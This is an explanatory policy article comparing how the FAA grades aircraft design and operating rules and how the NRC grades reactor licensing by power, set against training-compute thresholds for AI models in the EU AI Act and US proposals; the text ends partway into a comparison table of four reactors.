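# Graded regulatory tiers in aviation and nuclear power and compute-threshold tiers in AI proposals

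## What is a regulatory tier, and why compare aircraft, reactors and AI models?

A regulatory tier is a class of products or organisations that share one set of legal duties, lighter or heavier than those of the next class. Aviation and nuclear regulators have sorted aircraft and reactors into tiers for decades, on the principle that the effort of proving something safe should depend on the harm it could do. A law review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, traces the first such tier for AI models to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The European Union has since created its own, and American legislators have proposed several more.

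Each field covers a wide range. A Cessna Skyhawk, a common four-seat aeroplane, weighs at most 2,550 pounds at take-off, according to its maker, Textron Aviation (2024). Aeroplanes of that size fall under Part 23, the US design rules for smaller aeroplanes. *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, limits Part 23 to 19 passengers and 19,000 pounds. The FAA applies Part 25, the rules for large transport aeroplanes, to airliners.

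The gap is far larger among reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, lists an Idaho State University reactor with a licensed power of 5 watts in *Operating Nuclear Research and Test Reactors*. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*, a typical commercial power reactor produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 600 million times as much.

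AI models differ most visibly in how much computation goes into training them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates that Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, took about 5.4 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, take far more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest training run whose size is known, that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, some nine thousand times the small model's total. Developers often don't disclose the figures for their newest models.

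Regulators use seats, pounds, watts and operations as proxies, meaning measures that are easy to observe and that they expect to track the danger that matters. The number of passenger seats tracks how many people on board one crash could kill. Reactor power tracks how bad an accident could get. The NRC reasons that the low power of research reactors limits the consequences of an accident, so the emergency planning zone around one often ends at the walls of the reactor room. Computation is a less direct proxy, because it is supposed to track an AI model's capability, which is in turn supposed to track the harm the model could do. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", in a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

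### The four parts of a tier

A tier in any of these fields has four parts. The trigger measure is the quantity or fact that determines which tier something falls into. The threshold is the value of that measure at which one tier ends and the next begins. The other two parts are the duties that come with the tier and some way to change tier or get an exemption.

One NRC inspection rule has all four. The trigger measure is the licensed thermal power of a research or test reactor, and the threshold is 2 megawatts. NRC staff complete their inspection programme every year at reactors at or above that power, and every two years at reactors below it. A university that wants to run its reactor above its licensed power has to get its licence changed first, and if the new power reaches 2 megawatts, the inspections become yearly. Five of the 30 operating reactors on the NRC list of September 2024 are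 at or above the threshold, including one in Rhode Island licensed at exactly 2 megawatts.

Real tiers are often more complicated than this. A trigger can combine two measures. Part 23, for example, limits both passengers and weight, and an aeroplane that exceeds either limit leaves the tier.

In aviation, a good deal of the regulator's judgement goes into the fourth part. Early in each project the FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that a design will have to meet. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency can at that point grant an exemption from a rule, accept a different solution as equally safe, or write special conditions for the design. A manufacturer with a novel aircraft therefore negotiates over both which rules apply within its tier and whether it has met them.

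The EU has a simpler version for AI. Its AI Act, the main European law on the subject, places the most capable general-purpose models in an upper tier for models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong there if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the Act that a developer can contest the classification with arguments that the Commission then accepts or rejects, and that the Commission can place a model in the tier on its own initiative. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold without a new act of parliament.

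### From no duty to prohibition

The lightest tier carries no special duties. A language model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations normally falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the figure is not absolute.

The next duty is notification. A developer whose model enters the EU's upper tier must tell the Commission within two weeks, so the regulator learns that the model exists or soon will. A duty to publish documents informs the public too. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, with some latitude for older models whose records are incomplete. An outside audit goes further, because someone other than the developer checks whether the documents are true. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists such audits among the duties that a compute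 threshold could trigger. Research reactors have long faced a stricter check, in which government inspectors review their fuel handling, operator qualifications and emergency plans on site.

The tiers up to this point let the developer or operator proceed while others watch, but a licence requires them to wait for the regulator's approval. This is the largest single step in the range, and much of the argument over AI regulation is about whether to take it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) treated licensing as one option among several. They began with safety standards, registration and reporting, then considered licensing the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development.

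Aviation and nuclear power use three basic approvals of this sort:

- **Type certificate.** This is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, including all its component parts, once the applicant has shown that the design complies with the applicable standards. It covers the design alone, so a manufacturer also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines whether the factory can keep turning out aircraft that match.
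- **Airworthiness certificate.** This is the permission for one particular aircraft to fly. According to the FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*, it stays valid for as long as the aircraft matches its approved design, is in a condition for safe operation and receives its maintenance under the agency's rules, and it passes to the buyer on a sale.
- **Reactor licence.** This allows its holder to operate a particular reactor under continuing NRC oversight. For a power plant, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out, a company needs approval both to build and to operate, either through a construction permit and then an operating licence, or through one combined licence with tests that the plant must pass before it starts up.

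These approvals apply to a design, a single machine, or a facility with an operator, while an AI threshold applies to a model. Every copy of a trained model is identical until somebody alters it, so one decision can cover all the copies, much as a type certificate covers a whole production line. The comparison becomes weaker once customers fine-tune their copies, or train them further for their own purposes.

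Requiring a licence before construction, rather than only before use, prevents a company from building first and risking refusal later. The NRC's construction permit is the standard example. The company must first submit a safety analysis and an environmental assessment, an independent advisory committee reviews the application, and the law requires a public hearing. The AI equivalent is a permit before training, because training is when a developer builds the model. One American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required developers of high-compute models to file a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Developers of smaller models would only have had to register and run benchmark tests.

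The strictest tier is prohibition. Some authors propose a ceiling on training compute above which nobody may develop or deploy a model. The exceptions they suggest include an international safety consortium and training runs with strong evidence of safety.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

People in the field use "compute" to mean either the chips or the work the chips do. These laws and proposals use training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that comparison FLOP per second is the car's speed.

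For most large language models, a rule of thumb gives the total training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from).

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

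Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a good example, because the company published all the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama Team gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the Biden order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

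A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, so it can calculate a model's training compute, and therefore its tier, before training starts. An aircraft manufacturer likewise knows the seat count before building the plane. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. Among the unnamed models whose totals the European Commission calculated, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the first.

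The rule suits "dense" models, in which every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and *UberWeb* counts only those. For other kinds of model, the Commission offers a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image generator that had used 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed the chips ran at half their peak speed and calculated about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

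It is harder to decide which compute to count, and there is no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. Under the AI Act, the total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one. Inference compute, which a trained model uses when it answers or acts, is a separate quantity, and over the life of a popular model it can far exceed the training total.

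### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers on AI policy have used nuclear precedents more often than most other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history or institutions, and groups them by the problem they address. Three of the four groups cover, respectively, early control of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, and international institutions and treaties. Their examples are the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, deterrence, arms control and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

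Those are lessons from nuclear weapons, and they have little bearing on tiers. Arms control deals with states that may cheat and tries to keep bombs from spreading, whereas the NRC mostly deals with licence holders that want their plants to run safely but might fail. The two can look alike in AI policy because both involve compute. Some of the works in the review liken advanced chips to uranium and propose restricting who can obtain them. A compute threshold uses a count of operations to decide which duties a developer owes, and does not restrict access to chips.

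The fourth group, on domestic safety regulation, is the relevant one. Hatz describes it as fairly new and "quite optimistic". Researchers in this group look at reactor safety alongside civil aviation, medicines and finance, and treat the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for an AI regulator. They want an outside body with technical expertise, better incident reporting, and a requirement that developers show risks stay below limits fixed in advance. In describing this work, Hatz says little about how the two agencies grade their requirements by size or power.

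Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software with countless uses, that it changes fast, and that experts disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since it can supply concepts, warn against past failures and make it possible to discuss bold proposals. That is a fair defence of much of the literature, but not of a compute threshold modelled on seats or watts. Such a threshold transfers a policy directly from one field to another, which Hatz accepts does require close similarity. Its defenders have to show that the number of computing operations tracks harm well enough to set tiers as seats and watts do.

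## How do aircraft design rules change with size and use?

The FAA classifies civil aircraft separately for design and operation. Its design rules depend mainly on size and speed, and they determine how much a manufacturer must prove before selling an aircraft. Its operating rules depend on how people use the aircraft, so the same aircraft can fall under different operating rules within a day.

### From ultralights to airliners

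The lightest tier is for ultralights, which Part 103 of the federal aviation rules defines by purpose and several physical limits together. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an ultralight carries one person and is used only for recreation or sport. A powered ultralight weighs less than 254 pounds empty, holds at most 5 US gallons of fuel, flies no faster than 55 knots at full power, and has a stall speed (the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up) of 24 knots or less. An unpowered one weighs less than 155 pounds.

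Within those limits, the machine needs no airworthiness certificate or registration, and the pilot needs no licence, medical certificate or minimum experience. On request, the pilot must let the FAA inspect the machine and provide evidence that it belongs in the tier. Part 103 also bars flights over towns and crowds and largely confines ultralights to daylight. The FAA thus protects other people by limiting the machine's weight, speed and where it can fly, rather than by setting detailed design standards.

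A 2025 rule called MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification) rewrote the next tier, light-sport aircraft, and its design provisions took effect in July 2026. Under § 22.100 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a light-sport aeroplane may have up to four seats, including the pilot's. It must stall at no more than 61 knots in its landing configuration, fly no faster than 250 knots in level flight and have an unpressurised cabin. Other light-sport aircraft, such as gliders and helicopters, may have up to two seats. The tier has no weight limit.

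A light-sport manufacturer designs its aircraft to consensus standards and signs a statement of compliance for each one it delivers. These standards are technical specifications that manufacturers, pilots, regulators and others draft together in a standards body and that the FAA then accepts. The FAA does not approve the design or production, as its *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* explains, but it inspects each finished aircraft before issuing an airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer must give six months' notice before delivering a new model so that the FAA can schedule an audit if it has the staff.

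Self-declaration worked poorly at first. According to the FAA's 2023 proposal, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (MOSAIC), the agency assessed 14 light-sport manufacturers and concluded in a 2010 report that most of the facilities could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards they had signed for. The FAA responded with regular audits. Since July 2026, the employees who check compliance and sign the statements have also needed training for the job.

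The FAA also enforces the tier's upper limits. An owner who alters an older light-sport aircraft beyond its original limits on weight, seats or speed can no longer use its certificate. A new certificate requires a new statement from the manufacturer under the 2026 standards, which the FAA warns may be impractical or expensive to obtain.

Part 23 is the next tier after self-declaration. The manufacturer needs a type certificate and a production certificate, and the FAA decides whether the evidence is good enough. Part 25 applies above 19 passengers or 19,000 pounds and has no upper size limit, so it covers both a large business jet and an Airbus A380. Its requirements reflect how many people are on board. For example, the manufacturer of an aeroplane with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits.

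Part 25 remains the more detailed and prescriptive of the two. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to write into it the exemptions and special conditions it grants most often, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The agency had been handling these one project at a time.

Amateur-built and research aircraft stand to one side of this sequence, because they fly on experimental certificates without meeting any of these design standards.

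### Inside Part 23

Part 23 covers both two-seat trainers and 19-seat turboprops, so the FAA also grades the requirements within it. For decades it did so mainly by weight and engine type, with a separate "commuter" category at the top. Amendment 23-64, published in December 2016 and effective in August 2017, replaced those divisions with four certification levels and two speed classes.

The levels depend on the number of passenger seats, excluding pilots. Level 1 covers aeroplanes with no more than one passenger seat, Level 2 those with two to six, Level 3 those with seven to nine, and Level 4 those with ten to nineteen. The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) abbreviates the scheme to "1/6/9/19 pax". An aeroplane is low-speed if its maximum operating speed is no more than 250 knots and Mach 0.6, and high-speed if it exceeds either limit. A new four-seater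 like the Skyhawk would be a low-speed Level 2 design, while a jet with five passenger seats that cruises at Mach 0.7 would be a high-speed Level 2 design.

Individual rules then set requirements by level. If an engine fails just after take-off, a low-speed, twin-engine Level 3 aeroplane must be able to climb at a gradient of 1%, while a Level 4 aeroplane must manage 2%. A high-speed Level 3 aeroplane must also manage 2%, so speed can raise the requirement even without extra seats.

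The rewrite's larger change was to how the rules were written. The old Part 23 often specified the engineering solution. Its rule on materials, for example, required strength values based on enough tests to meet a set statistical standard. If a single part carried the whole load, 99% of samples had to exceed the design value, with 95% confidence. If other parts could take over the load, 90% was enough. A manufacturer that wanted to use another kind of value had to persuade the FAA to make a special finding that the result was equally safe. Manufacturers with digital cockpits could face the same procedure over airspeed indicator markings, because the rule was written for a round dial.

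Amendment 23-64 sets the required safety result and leaves the method to an "accepted means of compliance", a documented way of meeting the rule that the FAA has agreed to in advance, usually a consensus standard. The FAA (2018) keeps a list of technical points that need special attention in Part 23 projects. Under the list's 2025 revision, a manufacturer fitting rechargeable lithium batteries has to use the new rules even if the rest of its aeroplane follows the old ones. The FAA will write new special conditions only where it finds the new rules inadequate. An applicant that proposes an untried means of compliance can expect closer scrutiny. Manufacturers can still follow most of the old prescriptions, because the FAA accepts the last version before the rewrite, with some exceptions, as one means of meeting the new rules.

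The FAA can accept a revised standard without changing the regulation, so updates take much less time. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*, reported the latest batch in November, covering stall behaviour, aircraft structures and electrical systems, among other subjects. The drawback is that more of the substance of the rules is now outside the public regulations. ASTM International, whose committees write most of these standards, holds the copyright and sells them.

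### How rare a catastrophic failure must be

Part 23 and Part 25 both require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is broadly one that would be expected to kill several occupants or a pilot, and usually to destroy the aircraft. The FAA attaches different numbers to "extremely improbable" for different aircraft. The numbers for small aeroplanes are in Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E (2011), which explains how to comply with the older version of Part 23, and the number for airliners is in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024).

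An autopilot fault could force the nose down so sharply, and so close to the ground, that the pilot cannot recover. The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what each system does, how it can fail and the consequences of each failure. Engineers would class this fault as catastrophic in any aeroplane, but the safety target depends on the type of aeroplane.

| Aeroplane | Highest acceptable average probability of each catastrophic failure, per flight hour |
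|---|---|
| Single piston engine, under 6,000 pounds | 10^-6 (one in a million) |
| Several piston engines or one turbine engine, under 6,000 pounds | 10^-7 |
| Other small aeroplanes, 6,000 pounds or more | 10^-8 |
| Commuter category, up to 19 passengers | 10^-9 (one in a billion) |
| Part 25 airliner | 10^-9 |

The numerical safety target changes most within Part 23. A 19-seat turboprop has the same target as a jumbo jet. That target is a thousand times stricter than the one for a small airplane with a single piston engine.

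Suppose the manufacturer builds the autopilot with two independent channels, either of which can block a bad command from the other, and each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours. The chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is about

10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8

That is a hundred times better than the piston single needs but ten times worse than the turboprop and the airliner need. The manufacturers of those two aircraft would have to buy more reliable parts or add a third channel. They would also have to show that the channels are independent, since a shared power supply or the same software error could disable all of them and make the multiplication invalid. For airliners, the rule that the FAA adopted in 2024 explicitly prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

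If every autopilot only just met its target, a thousand private aeroplanes each flying 200 hours a year would together have one such failure every five years. A thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one about every 330 years.

The two circulars derive their targets from the accident record. For single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, the FAA started from roughly one fatal accident per 10,000 hours flown in poor visibility. It attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, and assumed that such an aeroplane has about ten possible catastrophic failures to share the total:

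10^-4 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10^-6

For airliners it started from about one serious accident per million hours, used the same tenth, and assumed a hundred possible catastrophic failures:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

A factor of a hundred in the gap comes from the airliners' better safety record, and a factor of ten comes from the assumption that an airliner has ten times as many ways to fail catastrophically. The circulars describe the assumed counts of failure types, ten and a hundred, as arbitrary. Neither calculation uses the number of people on board.

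For designs under the rewritten Part 23, the FAA has accepted ASTM standard F3230 as a means of compliance. The standard serves the same purpose as the older circular and keeps the same scale, from 10^-6 to 10^-9.

### The safety continuum

The FAA explains its more lenient treatment of small aircraft by a principle it calls the "safety continuum", which is concerned with risk to people. In the final MOSAIC rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), the FAA says it bases the rigour of certification on how far an operation exposes the public to risk. Requirements tighten as an aircraft becomes more capable and its owner gains more freedom to use it. The FAA had applied this principle to Part 23 in the proposed rule two years earlier. An aeroplane that can carry 19 people has to meet stricter standards than one with two to four seats, because a crash would kill more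 people.

The number of people on board explains only part of the gap between the targets. With four people in the piston single and 180 in the airliner, the airliner carries 45 times as many people, but its target is 1,000 times stricter. Multiplying each target by the number on board gives, for each type of failure, up to 4 × 10^-6 expected deaths per flight hour for the piston single and 1.8 × 10^-7 for the airliner. The airliner therefore has to be about 22 times safer even when measured by expected deaths.

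Some of the remainder has a plausible justification. Airline passengers cannot judge the aircraft they board, whereas a private pilot chooses the aircraft, maintains it and decides whether to fly that day. The continuum allows for this through what the FAA calls operating privileges. For example, owners of light-sport aircraft may not carry passengers or cargo for hire, according to the FAA's summary of MOSAIC. Rules for small aeroplanes can also be too strict to be useful. If the airliner target applied to a four-seater, a new instrument that helps pilots in cloud might cost more than owners could afford, and they would go on flying without it.

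The FAA has tested the continuum against accident data. When it created the light-sport tier in 2004, it set requirements between those for experimental aircraft and those for normal Part 23 aeroplanes, and expected the fatal accident rate to fall in between as well. It later compared data from 2011 onwards for light-sport aeroplanes, amateur-built aeroplanes and small Part 23 aeroplanes. To keep the groups similar, it limited the last two to aeroplanes with a single piston engine and fixed landing gear. Amateur-built aeroplanes had the highest rate and Part 23 aeroplanes the lowest, with light-sport aeroplanes in between, as expected.

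The FAA believes this result validates the 2004 requirements. It fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design rules. Owners of amateur-built aeroplanes may differ from flight schools in how they fly, the kinds of trips they take and their training, and matching the engines and landing gear doesn't control for those differences.

### The same aeroplane under different operating rules

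If the aircraft's systems caused only about a tenth of the accidents used to set the failure targets, most of the danger came from weather, maintenance and pilots' decisions. The FAA addresses these risks through operating rules, which it grades by how the aircraft is used.

The same Beechcraft 1900D, a 19-seat turboprop certified in the old commuter category of Part 23, can fly under three sets of operating rules, depending on its use. A company that owns one and carries its own staff follows Part 91, the general rules for all flying. A charter firm that hires it out with a crew follows Part 135 and needs an air carrier certificate from the FAA. An airline that sells seats on it for scheduled flights follows Part 121, the strictest set.

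Weather limits and crew qualifications depend on how the aircraft is used. Under Part 91, a crew may usually begin an instrument approach even when the airport reports visibility below the landing minimum, and judge the conditions when they arrive. Parts 135 and 121 generally forbid this. On a private flight, the captain can hold a private licence with a rating for that type of aircraft. In scheduled service under Part 121, both pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. A dispatcher on the ground must also agree that each flight can go safely, and shares responsibility for it with the captain.

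Until the late 1990s, commuter airlines flew scheduled services on aeroplanes with 10 to 30 seats under Part 135 instead of the airline rules in Part 121. After several fatal crashes, the FAA moved these services into Part 121, arguing that ticketed passengers should get the same protection on small aeroplanes as on large ones. Scheduled services on aeroplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats mostly stayed under Part 135.

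Accident rates vary widely by use. In the early 2020s, general aviation, which is mostly private, business and training flights, had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. On scheduled flights under Part 121, only two accidents killed a passenger from 2010 to the end of 2024, over roughly 250 million flight hours, a rate about a thousand times lower. Then in January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people, far more than the two earlier accidents together. The accident rate for charter flights falls between the rates for private and airline flights.

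It would be a mistake to credit the thousandfold gap to the design rules, even though it happens to match the gap between the failure targets for a single-engine piston aircraft and an airliner. Airlines also have two professional pilots on every flight, dispatchers, better-equipped airports and stricter maintenance.

### Why the FAA replaced a weight limit with a stall-speed limit

From 2004 until MOSAIC, the main limit on a light-sport aircraft was a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds, or 1,430 pounds if it operated from water. It could have at most two seats, one piston engine and a top speed of 120 knots. It also had to stall at 45 knots or less without lowering its flaps, the hinged wing sections that allow slower flight.

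A heavier aircraft hits harder, which makes weight a plausible proxy for danger, but safety equipment also adds weight. The FAA concluded that its weight limit was keeping out whole-aircraft parachutes, airbags, stronger landing gear, more protective cabins and stall-resistant airframes. Over the years it had granted 11 exemptions from the limit to allow such features, one of them up to 1,850 pounds. Heavier aeroplanes are also steadier in turbulence, which reduces the pilot's workload.

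Part 103 avoids some of this problem because its 254-pound limit for powered ultralights excludes safety devices meant to be deployed in an emergency, so a designer can add a parachute without leaving the tier. A similar exclusion would have been harder to write for light-sport aircraft, because a stronger airframe is not a separate item whose weight can be subtracted.

The FAA chose stall speed instead, because it limits several dangers together. An aeroplane in level flight stays up as long as its wing produces lift equal to its weight, which gives a stall speed of

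stall speed = √(2 × weight ÷ (air density × wing area × maximum lift coefficient))

The FAA proposed limiting stall speed to 54 knots with flaps up and estimated that this would in effect hold aeroplanes to about 3,000 pounds. A stall speed limit restricts weight because, on an unchanged wing, stall speed rises with the square root of weight. If a 1,320-pound aeroplane stalls at 45 knots, the same wing carrying 3,000 pounds would stall at about 68. To carry that weight within the limit, the aeroplane would need a larger wing or one shaped to produce more lift before it stalls (a higher maximum lift coefficient).

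Stall speed also limits top speed, since most aeroplanes can fly no faster than three or four times their stall speed. Among 117 existing models that would have met the proposed limit, the fastest reached 220 knots and most stayed below 190. Most importantly, stall speed sets the lowest speed at which an aeroplane can land, and therefore how much energy it carries into a bad landing. This matters because 501 of the 984 light-sport accidents and incidents up to 2021 happened during landing, though only seven of those were fatal.

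Those landings took place under the old limits, however. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so going from 45 to 54 knots adds 44% per pound. A 3,000-pound aeroplane at 54 knots carries more than three times the energy of a 1,320-pound one at 45. The FAA acknowledged that low speeds help people survive crashes, but judged that better protection in the heavier aeroplane could make up for some of the lost safety. It called 54 knots a balance between the two.

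The final limit was looser, allowing light-sport aeroplanes to stall at up to 61 knots with flaps down. The FAA received more than 1,300 public comments on the proposal, and an FAA announcement lists higher stall speeds among the changes the agency made in response. The old Part 23 set the same 61-knot limit for most single-engine aeroplanes, also for survivability.

Sport pilots, who hold a simpler licence than private pilots, have a separate stall-speed limit. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* gives it as 59 knots with flaps up. The gap between this and the 61-knot limit for light-sport aeroplanes is more than two knots, because the 61-knot limit applies with flaps down and an aeroplane stalls at a higher speed with them up. Sport pilots will therefore not be allowed to fly some light-sport aeroplanes.

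According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the change lets sport pilots fly most single-engine four-seaters in service, including the Skyhawk, which weighs nearly twice the old limit. They may still carry only one passenger. The Skyhawk remains a Part 23 aeroplane, because an aircraft that has held a standard airworthiness certificate cannot move into the light-sport tier.

The FAA expects looser limits on light-sport aircraft to make flying safer overall by changing what people buy. Its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* lists among its aims making light-sport aircraft more attractive than aircraft lower on the safety continuum. A buyer who finds light-sport aircraft too small or too slow can build an experimental aeroplane from a kit, which doesn't have to meet any design standards. If a roomier light-sport model persuades that buyer to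 choose a factory-built aeroplane instead, the buyer gets an aircraft from a stricter tier.

The argument is sound for those buyers, but it does not cover a manufacturer that would otherwise have certified a new four-seater under Part 23. That company can now sign its own statement of compliance and avoid a type certificate, under standards that the FAA describes as usually less strict. Australian Flying's *FAA Administrator accepts MOSAIC standards* (2026) presents this as the attraction of the new tier, since manufacturers can build larger and stronger aircraft without full type certification. It will take years of sales and accident data to establish whether more aeroplanes move up or down the continuum. The manufacturer Van's delivered its first RV-12 under the new rules, bound for a Tennessee flight school, only in July 2026 (Ryan, *First MOSAIC-Compliant RV-12 Delivered at AirVenture*,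 2026).

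## How does the NRC scale its rules from teaching reactors to power plants?

The NRC's lighter treatment of small reactors began as an order from Congress, whereas the FAA developed its safety continuum largely on its own initiative. Section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to regulate research reactors only as much as it needs to protect public health, safety and national security. Congress also wanted the rules to permit "widespread and diverse research and development". The NRC therefore needs a reason for each requirement it adds for a university's teaching reactor.

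Adams's *The Application of a Graded Approach*, an NRC official's account of how the agency regulates these reactors, explains that this order leads the NRC to match its scrutiny to each reactor's safety significance. Its requirements generally increase from low-power research reactors to high-power research reactors, test reactors, and finally power reactors. A reactor's place in this sequence depends mostly on its power, but also on how its owner uses it.

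### Research or business

The NRC originally treated a research reactor as commercial if more than half the annual cost of owning and running it went to producing materials, products or energy for sale, or to selling services other than research, education and training. A commercial research reactor would face a stricter licensing process, similar to the one for test reactors. When Adams wrote, every research reactor in the country had a noncommercial licence.

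Congress loosened the test in 2019, in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. The operator of a research reactor may now devote up to 75% of the reactor's annual costs to selling energy and other services, with no more than 50% going to energy sales. Suppose a university spends 60% of its reactor budget irradiating silicon for chip makers and the rest on teaching. Its reactor would have counted as commercial under the old test but can now keep its research licence.

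Adams describes commercial research reactors as riskier than noncommercial ones. Selling a service doesn't change the fuel or the cooling system, but it could plausibly add risk because a reactor with customers is likely to run for longer hours and build up more radioactive material, and its operators may feel pressure to keep to a schedule. The share of costs devoted to sales is a rough proxy for these factors. Using it to set rules resembles the FAA's practice of applying stricter operating rules to an aeroplane once its owner sells seats on it.

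### Where the power thresholds come from

Two things that make a reactor accident dangerous increase with thermal power, the heat the reactor produces. The first is the amount of fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split, which a more powerful reactor makes faster. The second is decay heat, which these fragments keep giving off after the operators shut the reactor down. In a reactor that has run for a long time, decay heat starts at roughly 7% of operating power and falls to a little over 1% within an hour.

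Just after the chain reaction stops, a reactor's decay heat can be up to about 7 per cent of its operating power. For a 5-watt reactor, that is about a third of a watt, which needs no cooling system. A 250-kilowatt reactor produces up to 17.5 kilowatts of decay heat, and a 2-megawatt reactor up to 140 kilowatts. A power plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat must remove about 210 megawatts.

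The NRC draws the line between low-power and high-power research reactors at 2 megawatts because of decay heat and the amount of fission products. If a reactor below that level loses all its cooling water, air can generally keep the fuel cool enough. At 2 megawatts and above, depending on the design, air may not be enough to keep the fuel's metal cladding from failing, so the reactor could need an emergency cooling system. Reactors of this size can also make experimental samples strongly radioactive, which the NRC has to consider when licensing them.

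The NRC uses 2 megawatts as the cutoff for several requirements, but it doesn't always put a reactor of exactly that power on the same side of the cutoff. The 2-megawatt Rhode Island reactor is in the stricter class for inspections but in the second-highest category for emergency planning, because the highest covers only reactors above 2 megawatts.

A reactor above 10 megawatts is a test reactor, regardless of its use. The University of Missouri's reactor is licensed for exactly 10 megawatts, so it is a research reactor. The 20-megawatt reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory in Maryland, is the only test reactor operating under an NRC licence.

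The threshold drops to 1 megawatt for a reactor with any of these features:

- **Liquid fuel.** Solid fuel traps radioactive gases, but they escape easily from liquid fuel even in normal operation, so the plant needs extra equipment to contain them.
- **A fuel test loop.** This is a circuit that carries coolant through the core so that researchers can test fuel in it. Such experiments can release more fission products than small ones or ones without fuel.
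- **A large experimental space in the core.** The limit is 16 square inches in cross-section. If someone dropped a fuel element or a block of graphite into a larger space while the reactor was running, its power could surge and damage the fuel.

Abilene Christian University in Texas received a permit in 2024 to build a research reactor with molten-salt fuel. Its design power is 1 megawatt, the most a liquid-fuelled reactor can have without being classed as a test reactor.

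The definition of a test reactor dates from 1958, under the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. Adams reports that the historical record gives no clear reason for either the 10-megawatt or the 1-megawatt figure. The 10-megawatt figure appears to come from the radiation dose people would receive if a significant amount of fuel failed. The 16-square-inch figure may come from the 4-inch-square graphite blocks in use at these reactors, or from fuel elements 3 inches square.

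The physics readily supports a stricter class somewhere in this range, but the record contains no explanation for setting the line at 10 megawatts rather than 8 or 15. The line has stayed there for nearly seventy years.

### Four reactors compared

The table compares four reactors of very different power. Idaho State University has the 5-watt reactor, and Reed, a small liberal arts college in Oregon, has the 250-kilowatt one. The entries on hearings and committee review show what the NRC would require for a new noncommercial reactor of the same kind. They describe the law before 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed an Act that changed parts of nuclear licensing.

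| | Idaho State, 5 W | Reed College, 250 kW | NIST, 20 MW | Power plant, 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Research | Research | Test | Power |
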